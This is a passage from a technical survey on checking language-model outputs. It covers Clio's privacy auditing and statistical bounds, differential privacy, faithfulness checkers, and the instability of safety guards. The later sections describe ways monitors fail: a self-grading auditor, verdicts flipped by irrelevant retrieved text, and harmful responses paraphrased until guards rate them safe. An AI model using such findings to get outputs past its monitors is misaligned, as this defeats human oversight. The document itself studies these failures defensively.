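The true rate of private clusters can be above zero even when a check finds none. If a share p of all clusters were private, the probability of finding none among n independent clusters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

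The n in this formula is the number of clusters, because the postcondition applies to cluster descriptions and the auditor rated one description per cluster. Anthropic does not publish that number, since it could help people running coordinated abuse keep their activity too small for Clio to notice. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster when they estimate what a run costs. At that size, 5,000 conversations would make 50 clusters, but an appendix table lists 25,000 conversations for the same evaluation, which would make 250.

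| What is counted | n | 95% upper bound on the private share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (the wrong unit) | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Clusters, if the run had 5,000 conversations | 50 | 6% |
| Clusters, if the run had 25,000 conversations | 250 | 1.2% |

Counting conversations instead of clusters makes the evidence look a hundred times stronger than it is. A study of a million conversations would produce 10,000 clusters of this size, and at a rate of 6%, 600 of them would violate privacy. The actual rate may be far lower, and the scarcity of ratings below 5 suggests that few descriptions came close to the threshold. But to lower the bound to one in a thousand, Anthropic would need 3,000 clusters without a violation, or about 300,000 conversations.

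The bound also assumes that the checker never misses a private cluster. If the checker misses a share m of them, the bound rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). With 50 clusters and a checker that misses half of the private ones, the bound is 12%. If the checker misses all of them, a count of zero is no evidence of how many there are.

In this evaluation, the same version of Claude wrote the cluster descriptions and, as the auditor, both selected which to release and scored the whole system. An auditor will always find no private clusters among those released this way, because Clio removes every cluster that the auditor classifies as private. Human reviewers at Anthropic checked other parts of Clio, including the accuracy of 200 conversation summaries, but the privacy figures come from the auditor.

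If Claude does not detect that a job title and a rare hobby together identify someone, it may include both in a description and then rate that description 5. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could survive several layers if the layers' failures are correlated. Researchers have measured models' preference for their own output in other settings, but the 2024 evaluation does not measure it for Clio. The evaluation supports a narrower claim than Anthropic makes on its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, where it tells users that the system omits "private or sensitive details".

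### The outside test and the August 2026 audit

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes tests of a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations. The researchers found that an adversary could extract private facts from Clio's summaries, and that the auditing step was unreliable and missed even major leaks. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring measures such as better filtering at both summary steps and tighter limits on who can use Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

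In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had let three outside groups design studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only aggregated results, which Anthropic also published.

In the studies described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff also read every cluster description before sharing it, and they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic says it made these changes because the descriptions showed how users got around its safeguards, not for privacy reasons, so the figures are not a useful estimate of what the auditor misses.

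Anthropic then gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify a user or cause another harm covered by the company's written threat model. A threat model sets out what an adversary wants, knows and can do. The adversary in this one is a competent outsider with access to public information and the best available AI models, who wants to link a person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about them, or expose a small group or an organisation.

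The specialists identified nobody and found no violation, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Those phrases had passed the prompts, the auditor and the staff review, although they revealed nothing about any particular user. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

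One team's failure to find a leak in two weeks is better evidence than the 2024 score because the checkers were independent of both Claude and Anthropic. It doesn't give a bound like 3/n, though, because the team's attempts were not a random sample, and the value of the result depends on what they tried.

Annamalai and colleagues raise the same objection. In Anthropic's threat model, the adversary works only from published results. Anthropic also considered people who interfere with a study while it is under way, but judged the difficulty far out of proportion to the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to outside researchers and publishing the results gives some people both the means and the motive, a combination they say neither the threat model nor the audit covers. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on an attack being impractical, and they cite an Anthropic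 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already work at the necessary scale. They argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger adversary than the most likely one.

The two findings are compatible. The audit examined what an adversary could learn by only reading the real published data, while the outside test examined a more active adversary on a copy of the system with no real users. Nobody has shown a leak from Anthropic's own system. *Research highlight*, by a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, concedes that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer holds for the three studies Anthropic published in August.

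### Differential privacy instead of a verdict

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees difficult to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions in ordinary language. At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system for the same task that has one. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence what a procedure releases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible outputs,

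Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Urania treats each conversation as one record. If we ignore δ, adding or removing a conversation at ε = 0.1 can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. Someone who reads the output therefore learns almost nothing about whether the conversation was in the data, whatever else they know. At ε = 5, the factor can be as high as 148.

Urania adds random noise wherever conversations influence the result. It first computes noisy cluster centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200 for each conversation in a sample. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

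Because each conversation contributes at most five keywords, Urania can calculate how much noise to add to the keyword counts. If the counts have a privacy budget of ε = 1, the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 7. A keyword that a hundred conversations share will still be detectable, but one that occurs in a single conversation will be indistinguishable from noise.

The guarantee does not depend on any model recognising private information. Anything computed from a differentially private result is equally private, as long as the computation does not use the original data again. Even if the model that writes the summary ignored every instruction in its prompt, it would have no conversation to reveal. This resembles the capability-bound constraints in the first section, which hold because a component lacks the means to break them. However, the guarantee differs from Clio's. If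 hundreds of users mention the same small company, its name may become a frequent keyword, and differential privacy does not prevent its release.

Urania's privacy protections cause it to lose topics. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The second column gives the total privacy budget for all steps, including building the keyword list.

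| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one, mainly because the noisy clustering found fewer usable centres. Rare topics seem likely to disappear first, which matters because Anthropic built Clio partly to discover uses that nobody had anticipated. Even the "high privacy" setting has an ε of 5, which is a weak worst-case guarantee.

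A language model preferred Urania's remaining summaries to the other system's 62% to 70% of the time. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) suggests that general, frequent keywords make the text more concise. When the same kind of judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so even the preferred summaries described the original conversations poorly.

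The formal guarantee also gives some protection in practice when the privacy budget, ε, is too large for the guarantee to mean much in theory. Annamalai and colleagues found that a version of Urania with ε = 25 withstood their test much better than Clio's auditor did, though at ε = 50 it still failed in some settings. Urania is no longer the only option, as *SHIP* (2026) compares five strictly differentially private algorithms for such analysis.

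Google has since used Urania with a far stricter privacy budget. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. One conversation could therefore change the probability of any result by no more than about 4%. They still obtained about 800 clusters, on subjects such as restaurant menus and floor plans. The large sample helped because the same amount of noise matters less when counts are bigger. But the noise still prevented precise comparisons of how wordy or descriptive prompts were in different categories.

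Both guarantees cover single conversations, but most people have many. For a user with ten conversations, the bound uses ten times ε. With Google's ε of 0.04, all ten together can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.5. With an ε of 5, the limit is e^50, which is effectively no guarantee for that user.

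## Checking that a summary is faithful to its source

A summary is faithful when its source supports every claim it makes, whether or not those claims are true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is faithful even though the claim is false, and one that corrects it by calling water odourless is unfaithful. A guard can check faithfulness from the source and the summary alone, but would need outside evidence to check truth. A summary can leave out the source's most important finding and still be faithful, because only the claims it does make need support.

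Current models still write summaries containing claims that the source doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting them, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and publishes the share of summaries flagged by a checker it trained. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Rates are generally higher for long or technical articles. These figures include the checker's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 10% of faithful summaries, a model that never made an error would still have a rate of 10%.

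### Checking one claim at a time

The usual check has four steps. A model splits the summary into claims, a search finds the relevant passages in the source, a checker decides whether those passages support each claim, and the program combines the verdicts. Usually one unsupported claim is enough to fail the summary. Suppose the source reads:

"The clinic gave the new inhaler to 240 adults with mild asthma. After twelve weeks, most of those who had never smoked reported fewer attacks. The clinic will test the inhaler on children next year."

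The summary reads: "A clinic gave a new inhaler to 240 adults with mild asthma, and after twelve weeks most reported fewer attacks. It will test the inhaler on children next year."

| Claim in the summary | Relevant sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic gave the inhaler to 240 adults with mild asthma | First | Supported |
| After twelve weeks, most of these adults reported fewer attacks | Second | Unsupported, because the sentence covers only those who had never smoked |
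| The clinic will test the inhaler on children next year | Third | Supported |

The summary fails because it dropped a qualifier. The second claim may be true if the smokers improved too, but the source gives no result for them.

An earlier step can hide this error from the checker. If the splitting model writes only "most reported fewer attacks", the checker may interpret "most" as referring to the people in the source sentence. If the restriction were in a separate sentence, such as "These figures exclude smokers", the search might return the result without that sentence.

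Studies disagree about whether splitting helps. Most measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. With a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, it equals 1 − (m + f)/2, so guessing scores 50%. The correct answers come from human labels, so balanced accuracy measures agreement with people.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split sentences into two to four facts each. This raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, lowered that of their own best checker from 74.7% to 73.3%, and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o averaged 77.4% on four datasets when it judged whole summaries with its best prompt, and 73.0% when it judged separate claims. But a small trained checker,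 AlignScore-large, improved from 50.3% to 62.8% on the hardest of the four datasets when it received one claim at a time. Perhaps a large model can keep track of several facts at once, so splitting mainly gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Small trained checkers and large judges

A long response contains many claims, so the cost of each check matters. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, from the maintainers of the main benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, warns that checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as producing it. Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to do the same job with a 770-million-parameter model.

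Human-labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to construct training examples for MiniCheck. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. It then wrote one document that contained all the sentences and so supported the claim, and others that each left out one sentence and so usually did not. These examples teach MiniCheck to look for every fact and to combine information from different sentences. In a second method, GPT-4 summarised parts of real documents, and the researchers deleted sentences from those parts to see which facts lost their support. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing dataset. Because GPT-4 supplied many of the labels, MiniCheck could have acquired GPT-4's blind spots, as Privacy Filter could have acquired those of a GPT-5 model.

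MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 in 2024, with a balanced accuracy of 74.7% compared with GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the benchmark's roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The benchmark has since grown to 29,320 claims. A successor to MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters reached 77.4% on the larger version and takes about 200 milliseconds per check, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

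By November 2026, the top five models on the leaderboard were all decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. They scored between 78.5% and 79.5%, only one or two points above the 2024 successor.

Trained checkers can do much worse on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck correctly classified 71.7% of a set of synthetic financial claims, and 86.7% after further training on similar claims. The same training added only six and four points on two other financial datasets, so much of the gain was specific to the training material.

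*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | 18.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | 26.6% | $8.93 |

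Jev's and Astra's balanced accuracies are too close to tell apart with 495 claims (95% interval for the difference: −5.6 to 4.5 points). Jev wrongly passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra passed 28, a statistically clear difference in miss rates. Giving Astra more reasoning effort raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, although its prompt told it not to write out its reasoning.

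Astra misses fewer unsupported claims but raises more false alarms, so it is not always the better guard. If 5% of claims are unsupported, it raises about 18 extra false alarms for each extra unsupported claim it catches. Even ignoring price, an operator should prefer Astra only if releasing an unsupported claim does at least 18 times as much harm as a false alarm.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports results on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews. Experts had identified hallucinations in 20 of them. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained for the task, caught all 20 with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, working from a prompt, caught 17 with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. A person checking every review flagged by the trained model would read 272 reviews to find the 20, while a person checking those flagged by Opus would read about 20 to find 17. With so few real cases, the difference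 in detection may be due to chance, but the difference in workload is large.

### Results on summaries

The benchmark average covers summaries, answers to questions and other texts, but Hobbs and Hinson also report separate error rates for four sets of summaries. Their company, Genstrata, sells their system, GauntletScore, which asks models from three providers questions about each claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The table compares GauntletScore with one of those models, an unnamed commercial decision model they call Reader A.

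| Summaries of | Reader A: misses | Reader A: false alarms | GauntletScore: misses | GauntletScore: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles (several sentences) | 63% | 3% | 42% | 5% |
| BBC articles (one sentence) | 25% | 24% | 15% | 35% |
| Media interviews | 53% | 2% | 42% | 9% |
| Council meetings | 35% | 3% | 27% | 12% |

Reader A's balanced accuracy on the full benchmark is 77.9%, close to the leaders, but it missed 36 of the 57 unfaithful CNN summaries. Most of these summaries are largely correct but contain one error, such as a wrong date or two sides swapped. Reader A judged each summary as a whole. GauntletScore missed 24, and in 8 of 15 cases that it got right and Reader A got wrong, it found the error by checking the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting therefore seems to help more with long summaries than with the single sentences that Tang and colleagues mostly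 tested.

GauntletScore's average of 79.5% is no better than the best single model's. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it also did not perform significantly differently from the strongest of its own three models, a general-purpose frontier model. That model caught slightly more unsupported claims but also rejected slightly more supported ones. The news summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, and current models may make subtler errors.

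### From claims to whole summaries

A checker that is right about most claims can still be wrong about most summaries. If it raises false alarms on a share f of supported claims, independently, it flags a faithful summary of k claims with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If exactly one of the k claims is unsupported, the summary passes only when the checker misses that claim and raises no false alarm on the others, which has probability

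m(1 − f)^(k−1)

The next table applies the error rates for council meetings, treating each sentence as a claim.

| Claims in the summary | Reader A flags a faithful summary | Reader A passes one with a single error | GauntletScore flags a faithful summary | GauntletScore passes one with a single error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 35% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | 13% | 32% | 47% | 16% |
| 10 | 24% | 28% | 72% | 9% |
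| 20 | 42% | 21% | 92% | 2% |

Both checkers raise more false alarms on longer summaries, which is the only reason they seem to get better at stopping unfaithful ones. GauntletScore still misses the unsupported claim itself 27% of the time. Which claim caused the alarm doesn't matter if the program blocks the whole summary, but if it deletes or rewrites only the flagged claims, the real error often remains.

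As with missed personal data, the errors probably cluster, so fewer faithful summaries would attract a false alarm than the table suggests.

### Hard cases: FaithBench and FaithJudge

Many unfaithful summaries are easy to catch, so average scores give little idea of how well checkers do on difficult ones. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from difficult cases. They ran five popular detectors on summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most often. They then removed articles that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport, which left 75 articles with ten summaries each. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled the 750 summaries.

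RAGAS, which splits summaries into claims and checks them with GPT-4o, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with a simple prompt, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were failures to catch serious errors.

Selecting summaries on which the five detectors disagree lowers those detectors' scores. When they split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%, however accurate they are on other summaries. But the selection can't fully explain the low scores, because MiniCheck was not among the five and did no better.

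Tamber and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FaithBench, later tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. This model also had no part in the selection. With one prompt, it scored between 75.6% and 83.2% on three ordinary sets of summaries and 63.3% on FaithBench. A different prompt raised its FaithBench score to 68.8%, the best result without extra help.

Their own method, FaithJudge, also shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by human annotators. With nine such summaries in its prompt, o3-mini reached 84.0%. It missed 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). GPT-4o reached 79.5%, and a majority vote of three or four models did no better than o3-mini alone. The FaithJudge scores are not directly comparable with the original 62.3%, because Tamber and colleagues left out summaries with ambiguous labels.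 The models in both studies are also much less capable than current ones.

The gain from 68.8% to 84.0% suggests that judges fail on hard cases partly because they don't know which details summarisers tend to get wrong in a given article. Few runtime guards can use this method, since a new document has no annotated summaries. It could work where a system summarises the same documents many times, as a help desk might do with a company's policies.

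### When annotators disagree

The FaithBench annotators also found these cases hard. They first worked alone and then discussed their differences, without having to agree. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Before discussion, α was close to 0 for some batches. After discussion, it was 0.749 on summaries labelled either consistent or clearly wrong, and between 0.58 and 0.68 with borderline labels included.

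The borderline labels are "benign" and "questionable". A benign hallucination adds something that the source lacks but a reader would accept. If the summary of the inhaler trial called asthma "a lung condition", it would break the strict definition of faithfulness, but few people would object. A case is questionable when people disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

The results change considerably depending on which of these labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 48% on FaithBench when only clear and harmful errors counted, which put it joint third of ten models. When all the labels counted, its rate was 83% and it came seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 67%.

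A judge also has to decide which departures from the source to flag. FaithJudge with o3-mini flagged 81% of the clearly harmful summaries, 57% of the questionable ones, 40% of the benign ones and 13% of the consistent ones. The 60% of benign summaries that passed are misses for an operator who wants only strictly faithful text, and the 40% that were flagged are false alarms for one who welcomes helpful background. The postcondition therefore needs to specify whether a summary may add common knowledge, and the human labels used to test the guard need to follow the same rule.

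Errors in the labels limit how well any checker can score. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%. Label errors may partly explain why scores on ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, have barely changed. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%.

Wrong labels can also make two checkers look more alike than they are, because both are marked wrong when they correctly contradict a label. Jev and Astra both contradicted the label on 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The models may have been right on some of those claims.

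### Judges from several developers

A judge may also favour text by models from its own family, and Google DeepMind designed its FACTS Grounding benchmark with this in mind. Each of the benchmark's 1,719 tasks has a document and a request that needs a long answer based only on that document (Google DeepMind, 2024). *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage assessment in which judges first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, then decide whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. Without the first stage, a model could score well with short answers that claim almost nothing.

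The original judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the final score combines their verdicts. If each judge gave models from its own family a three-point bonus, averaging the three scores would leave each family with a one-point bonus. This would not affect comparisons among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but models from other developers would still be at a one-point disadvantage.

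Tamber and colleagues looked for bias toward a judge's own model family in FaithJudge, with o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 31 in its own answers and 29 in o3-mini's, so neither it nor o3-mini ranked itself first. This is weak evidence against a large bias, because a judge can be too lenient with its own family and still rank another model higher.

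Judges also become outdated. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark with the same tasks but newer judges, so the same answers can receive different scores on the two versions.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

A program can accept the verdicts in which the judge is confident and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts match human judgments.

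The guarantee depends on examples that people have labelled. For a given confidence threshold, n is the number of accepted verdicts, meaning those above the threshold, and k is the number of these that contradict the human label. The 95% upper bound on the true error rate is the rate at which k or fewer errors in n verdicts would have a probability of only 5%. With no errors, this is the 3/n bound that applied to Clio's clusters. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, at most 4% of the accepted verdicts can be wrong if there are 100 of them, and about 8% if there are 1,000.

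Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best result would invalidate the bound, because some thresholds look good by luck. One valid procedure starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last one before the bound first exceeds the target.

Jung and colleagues use a series of judges, starting with cheap ones and moving to a stronger one when a judge's confidence is too low. They tested the series on a subset of Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people on this subset. The series, which included the small model Mistral-7B, guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict in almost 80% of cases.

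The operator of a guard needs a bound on its miss rate, the share of unfaithful summaries it accepts, and not just on its overall disagreement with people. If 2% of summaries are unfaithful, a judge that calls every summary faithful disagrees with people only 2% of the time, yet it misses every unfaithful one. Only unfaithful examples count towards measuring the miss rate. Showing that it is below 10% takes about 30 of them, even if the judge catches every one. At a rate of 2%, people would have to label about 1,500 summaries to find 30 unfaithful ones.

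Do Rosario and Atef measured what happens when Jev answers only if its confidence is high enough:

| Share of claims that Jev answers | Share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct | Miss rate on the claims it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 83% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 56% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

These measurements are not guarantees. The 97.1% in the last row corresponds to 2 errors among about 69 "supported" verdicts. Even if Do Rosario and Atef had fixed that row's threshold in advance, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%.

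They also simulated a system that sends Jev's less confident cases to Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the confidence threshold on the same claims used for scoring, but 74.1%, about the same as for Astra alone, when they chose it on separate claims. The combination cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra alone, but it missed 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14.1%. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave about the same balanced accuracy, because Jev's confidence is only a moderate guide to its own errors. A randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 72% of the time. They could not simulate the reverse order, with Astra first, because OpenAI's interface does not provide probabilities for Astra's answers.

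Requiring two models to be confident improves accuracy but yields verdicts on fewer claims. In GauntletScore, two decision models both found a claim supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those 5,911 verdicts were correct. That accuracy is partly due to the benchmark, in which 78% of claims are supported.

Any such threshold is reliable only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set on news summaries may fail on financial reports, where MiniCheck needed further training. It may also fail when the operator replaces the guarded model, because the new model can make different errors about the same documents. The operator then has to label a new sample and reset the threshold.

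## Guard verdicts that change with the surrounding text

A guard may reverse its verdict on an output when only the surrounding text changes, even if nobody is trying to mislead it. Systems that use retrieval are especially exposed. They search documents for passages related to the user's question and add them to the guarded model's prompt. Guards that check answers for harmful content often read the prompt too, so they may also see the passages.

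### Harmless documents and flipped verdicts

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested how such passages affect five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers used as judges. They collected 6,795 harmful requests from public benchmarks and, for each request, used a keyword search to find five related passages in English Wikipedia.

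In the test of input checks, each guard judged the requests with and without the passages. In the test of output checks, eight models answered the requests with the passages in the prompt, producing 54,179 answers. Each guard judged every answer twice, once alongside the plain request and once alongside the request with its passages. A flip is a pair of verdicts that differ. The passages were harmless and the answer was the same both times, so an ideal guard would never flip. The guards ran at temperature zero, which removes most random variation.

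| Text checked | Flip rate, range over five guards | Average flip rate | Flips from a correct verdict to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (input) | 3–24% | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers (output) | 5–15% | 8.4% | 64% of a sample of 150 |

Some flips correct a mistake, so a flip rate is not an error rate. If 64% of the output flips turn a correct verdict into a wrong one and 36% do the reverse, the passages lower the guards' accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points (0.28 × 8.4). It would be hard to tell from an average accuracy score that one verdict in twelve depends on irrelevant text.

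The encyclopedic passages raised the average miss rate on harmful requests by 7.3 percentage points. On harmless requests, they flipped about 14% of verdicts, and two-thirds of those flips removed a false alarm, so the passages seem to push input guards towards "safe". Output flips were more evenly divided, with 46.5% of a sample of 200 going from safe to unsafe. Moving the guard's threshold in either direction would therefore prevent some of these errors and add others.

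Stability on requests did not predict stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate of all five guards on requests but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on requests and the least stable on answers. One passage flipped 12.4% of its verdicts on answers, and eight passages flipped 15.5%.

The study also tested two remedies. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages lowered the output flip rate only slightly for all five guards, and having gpt-oss-120b reason more lowered its rate by about 1.5 points. Hiding the passages from the guard is simpler and can work when the guard checks for harmful content, but a guard that checks whether the output is faithful to the passages has to read them.

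### The same guard on eight models' answers

The eight models that wrote the answers were three Llama models, two versions of Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and the two gpt-oss models. She and colleagues found that a single guard's flip rate could vary widely from one model's answers to another's. The models answered almost exactly the same requests, so these differences must come from the answers. The models' ranking by flip rate also changed with the guard. Gemma's answers caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most in gpt-oss-20b.

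Stability depends on the pairing of guard and guarded model, because the order of models by flip rate changes from guard to guard. If the only difference were that some models write more borderline answers, every guard should flip most on those models. An operator who picks the guard with the lowest average flip rate could get one that is unusually unstable on the model it will check.

The comparison does not show which features of an answer cause this, which She et al. call an open problem. It also can't show whether miss rates vary in the same way, because nearly all the answers lack human labels. A low flip rate does not mean that a guard is accurate, since a guard that passed every answer would have a flip rate of zero.

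*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured accuracy and found that guards' F1 scores varied considerably with the model that wrote the response. It suggests that some guards learned from too narrow a set of responses. Llama Guard's training responses came from Llama models, while WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from a wider range and generalised better. These guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

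The violations also differ between models. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Of these prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. The share of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. This difference alone changes a guard's precision. If a guard missed 12% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 1.1% of the others, 84% of its alarms would be correct for Gemma but only 55% for Qwen.

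Those are roughly the error rates that Llama Guard 3 reached after Mishra and colleagues trained it further on these models' answers. Before that training, it missed 55% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the definition of harm used by the labelling model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with each of two human annotators on at least 92% of a sample. The test answers came from the same seven models as the training answers, so the result does not show how the guard would perform on other models' answers.

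### How the prompt and the wording affect a verdict

A guard that checks responses may react partly to the prompt. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge the response. Because the response was safe both times, any extra unsafe verdicts with the unsafe prompt are false alarms.

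| Guard | Rise in unsafe verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42 |
| WildGuard | 31 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21 |
| Granite Guardian | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which almost eliminates the problem. But separate instructions do not make a guard accurate. In the same study, the three sizes of ShieldGemma had average F1 scores between 35% and 75% on six benchmarks, while WildGuard scored 84.8%.

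LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own proposal. An ordinary guard learns to predict a one-word verdict from the whole conversation, so it can rely on anything that tends to accompany that verdict, including a harmful prompt. LLaDA-Guard hides some words of the response and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the response is unsafe and then that it is safe. It computes

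s = log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

and flags the response if s is above zero. The prompt is the same in both terms, so it affects the score only by changing how well each label accounts for the response's words. LLaDA-Guard's F1 of 84.9% was no real improvement on WildGuard's, so the benefit is mainly in stability and better-calibrated confidence. By default it needs six scoring passes per text, where an ordinary guard typically needs one.

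Rewording the response can also change the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase responses and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Among responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Among responses that it had confidently rated safe, less than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. This asymmetry makes it riskier to send a blocked draft back for rewriting, because the new version may pass even if its meaning hasn't changed.

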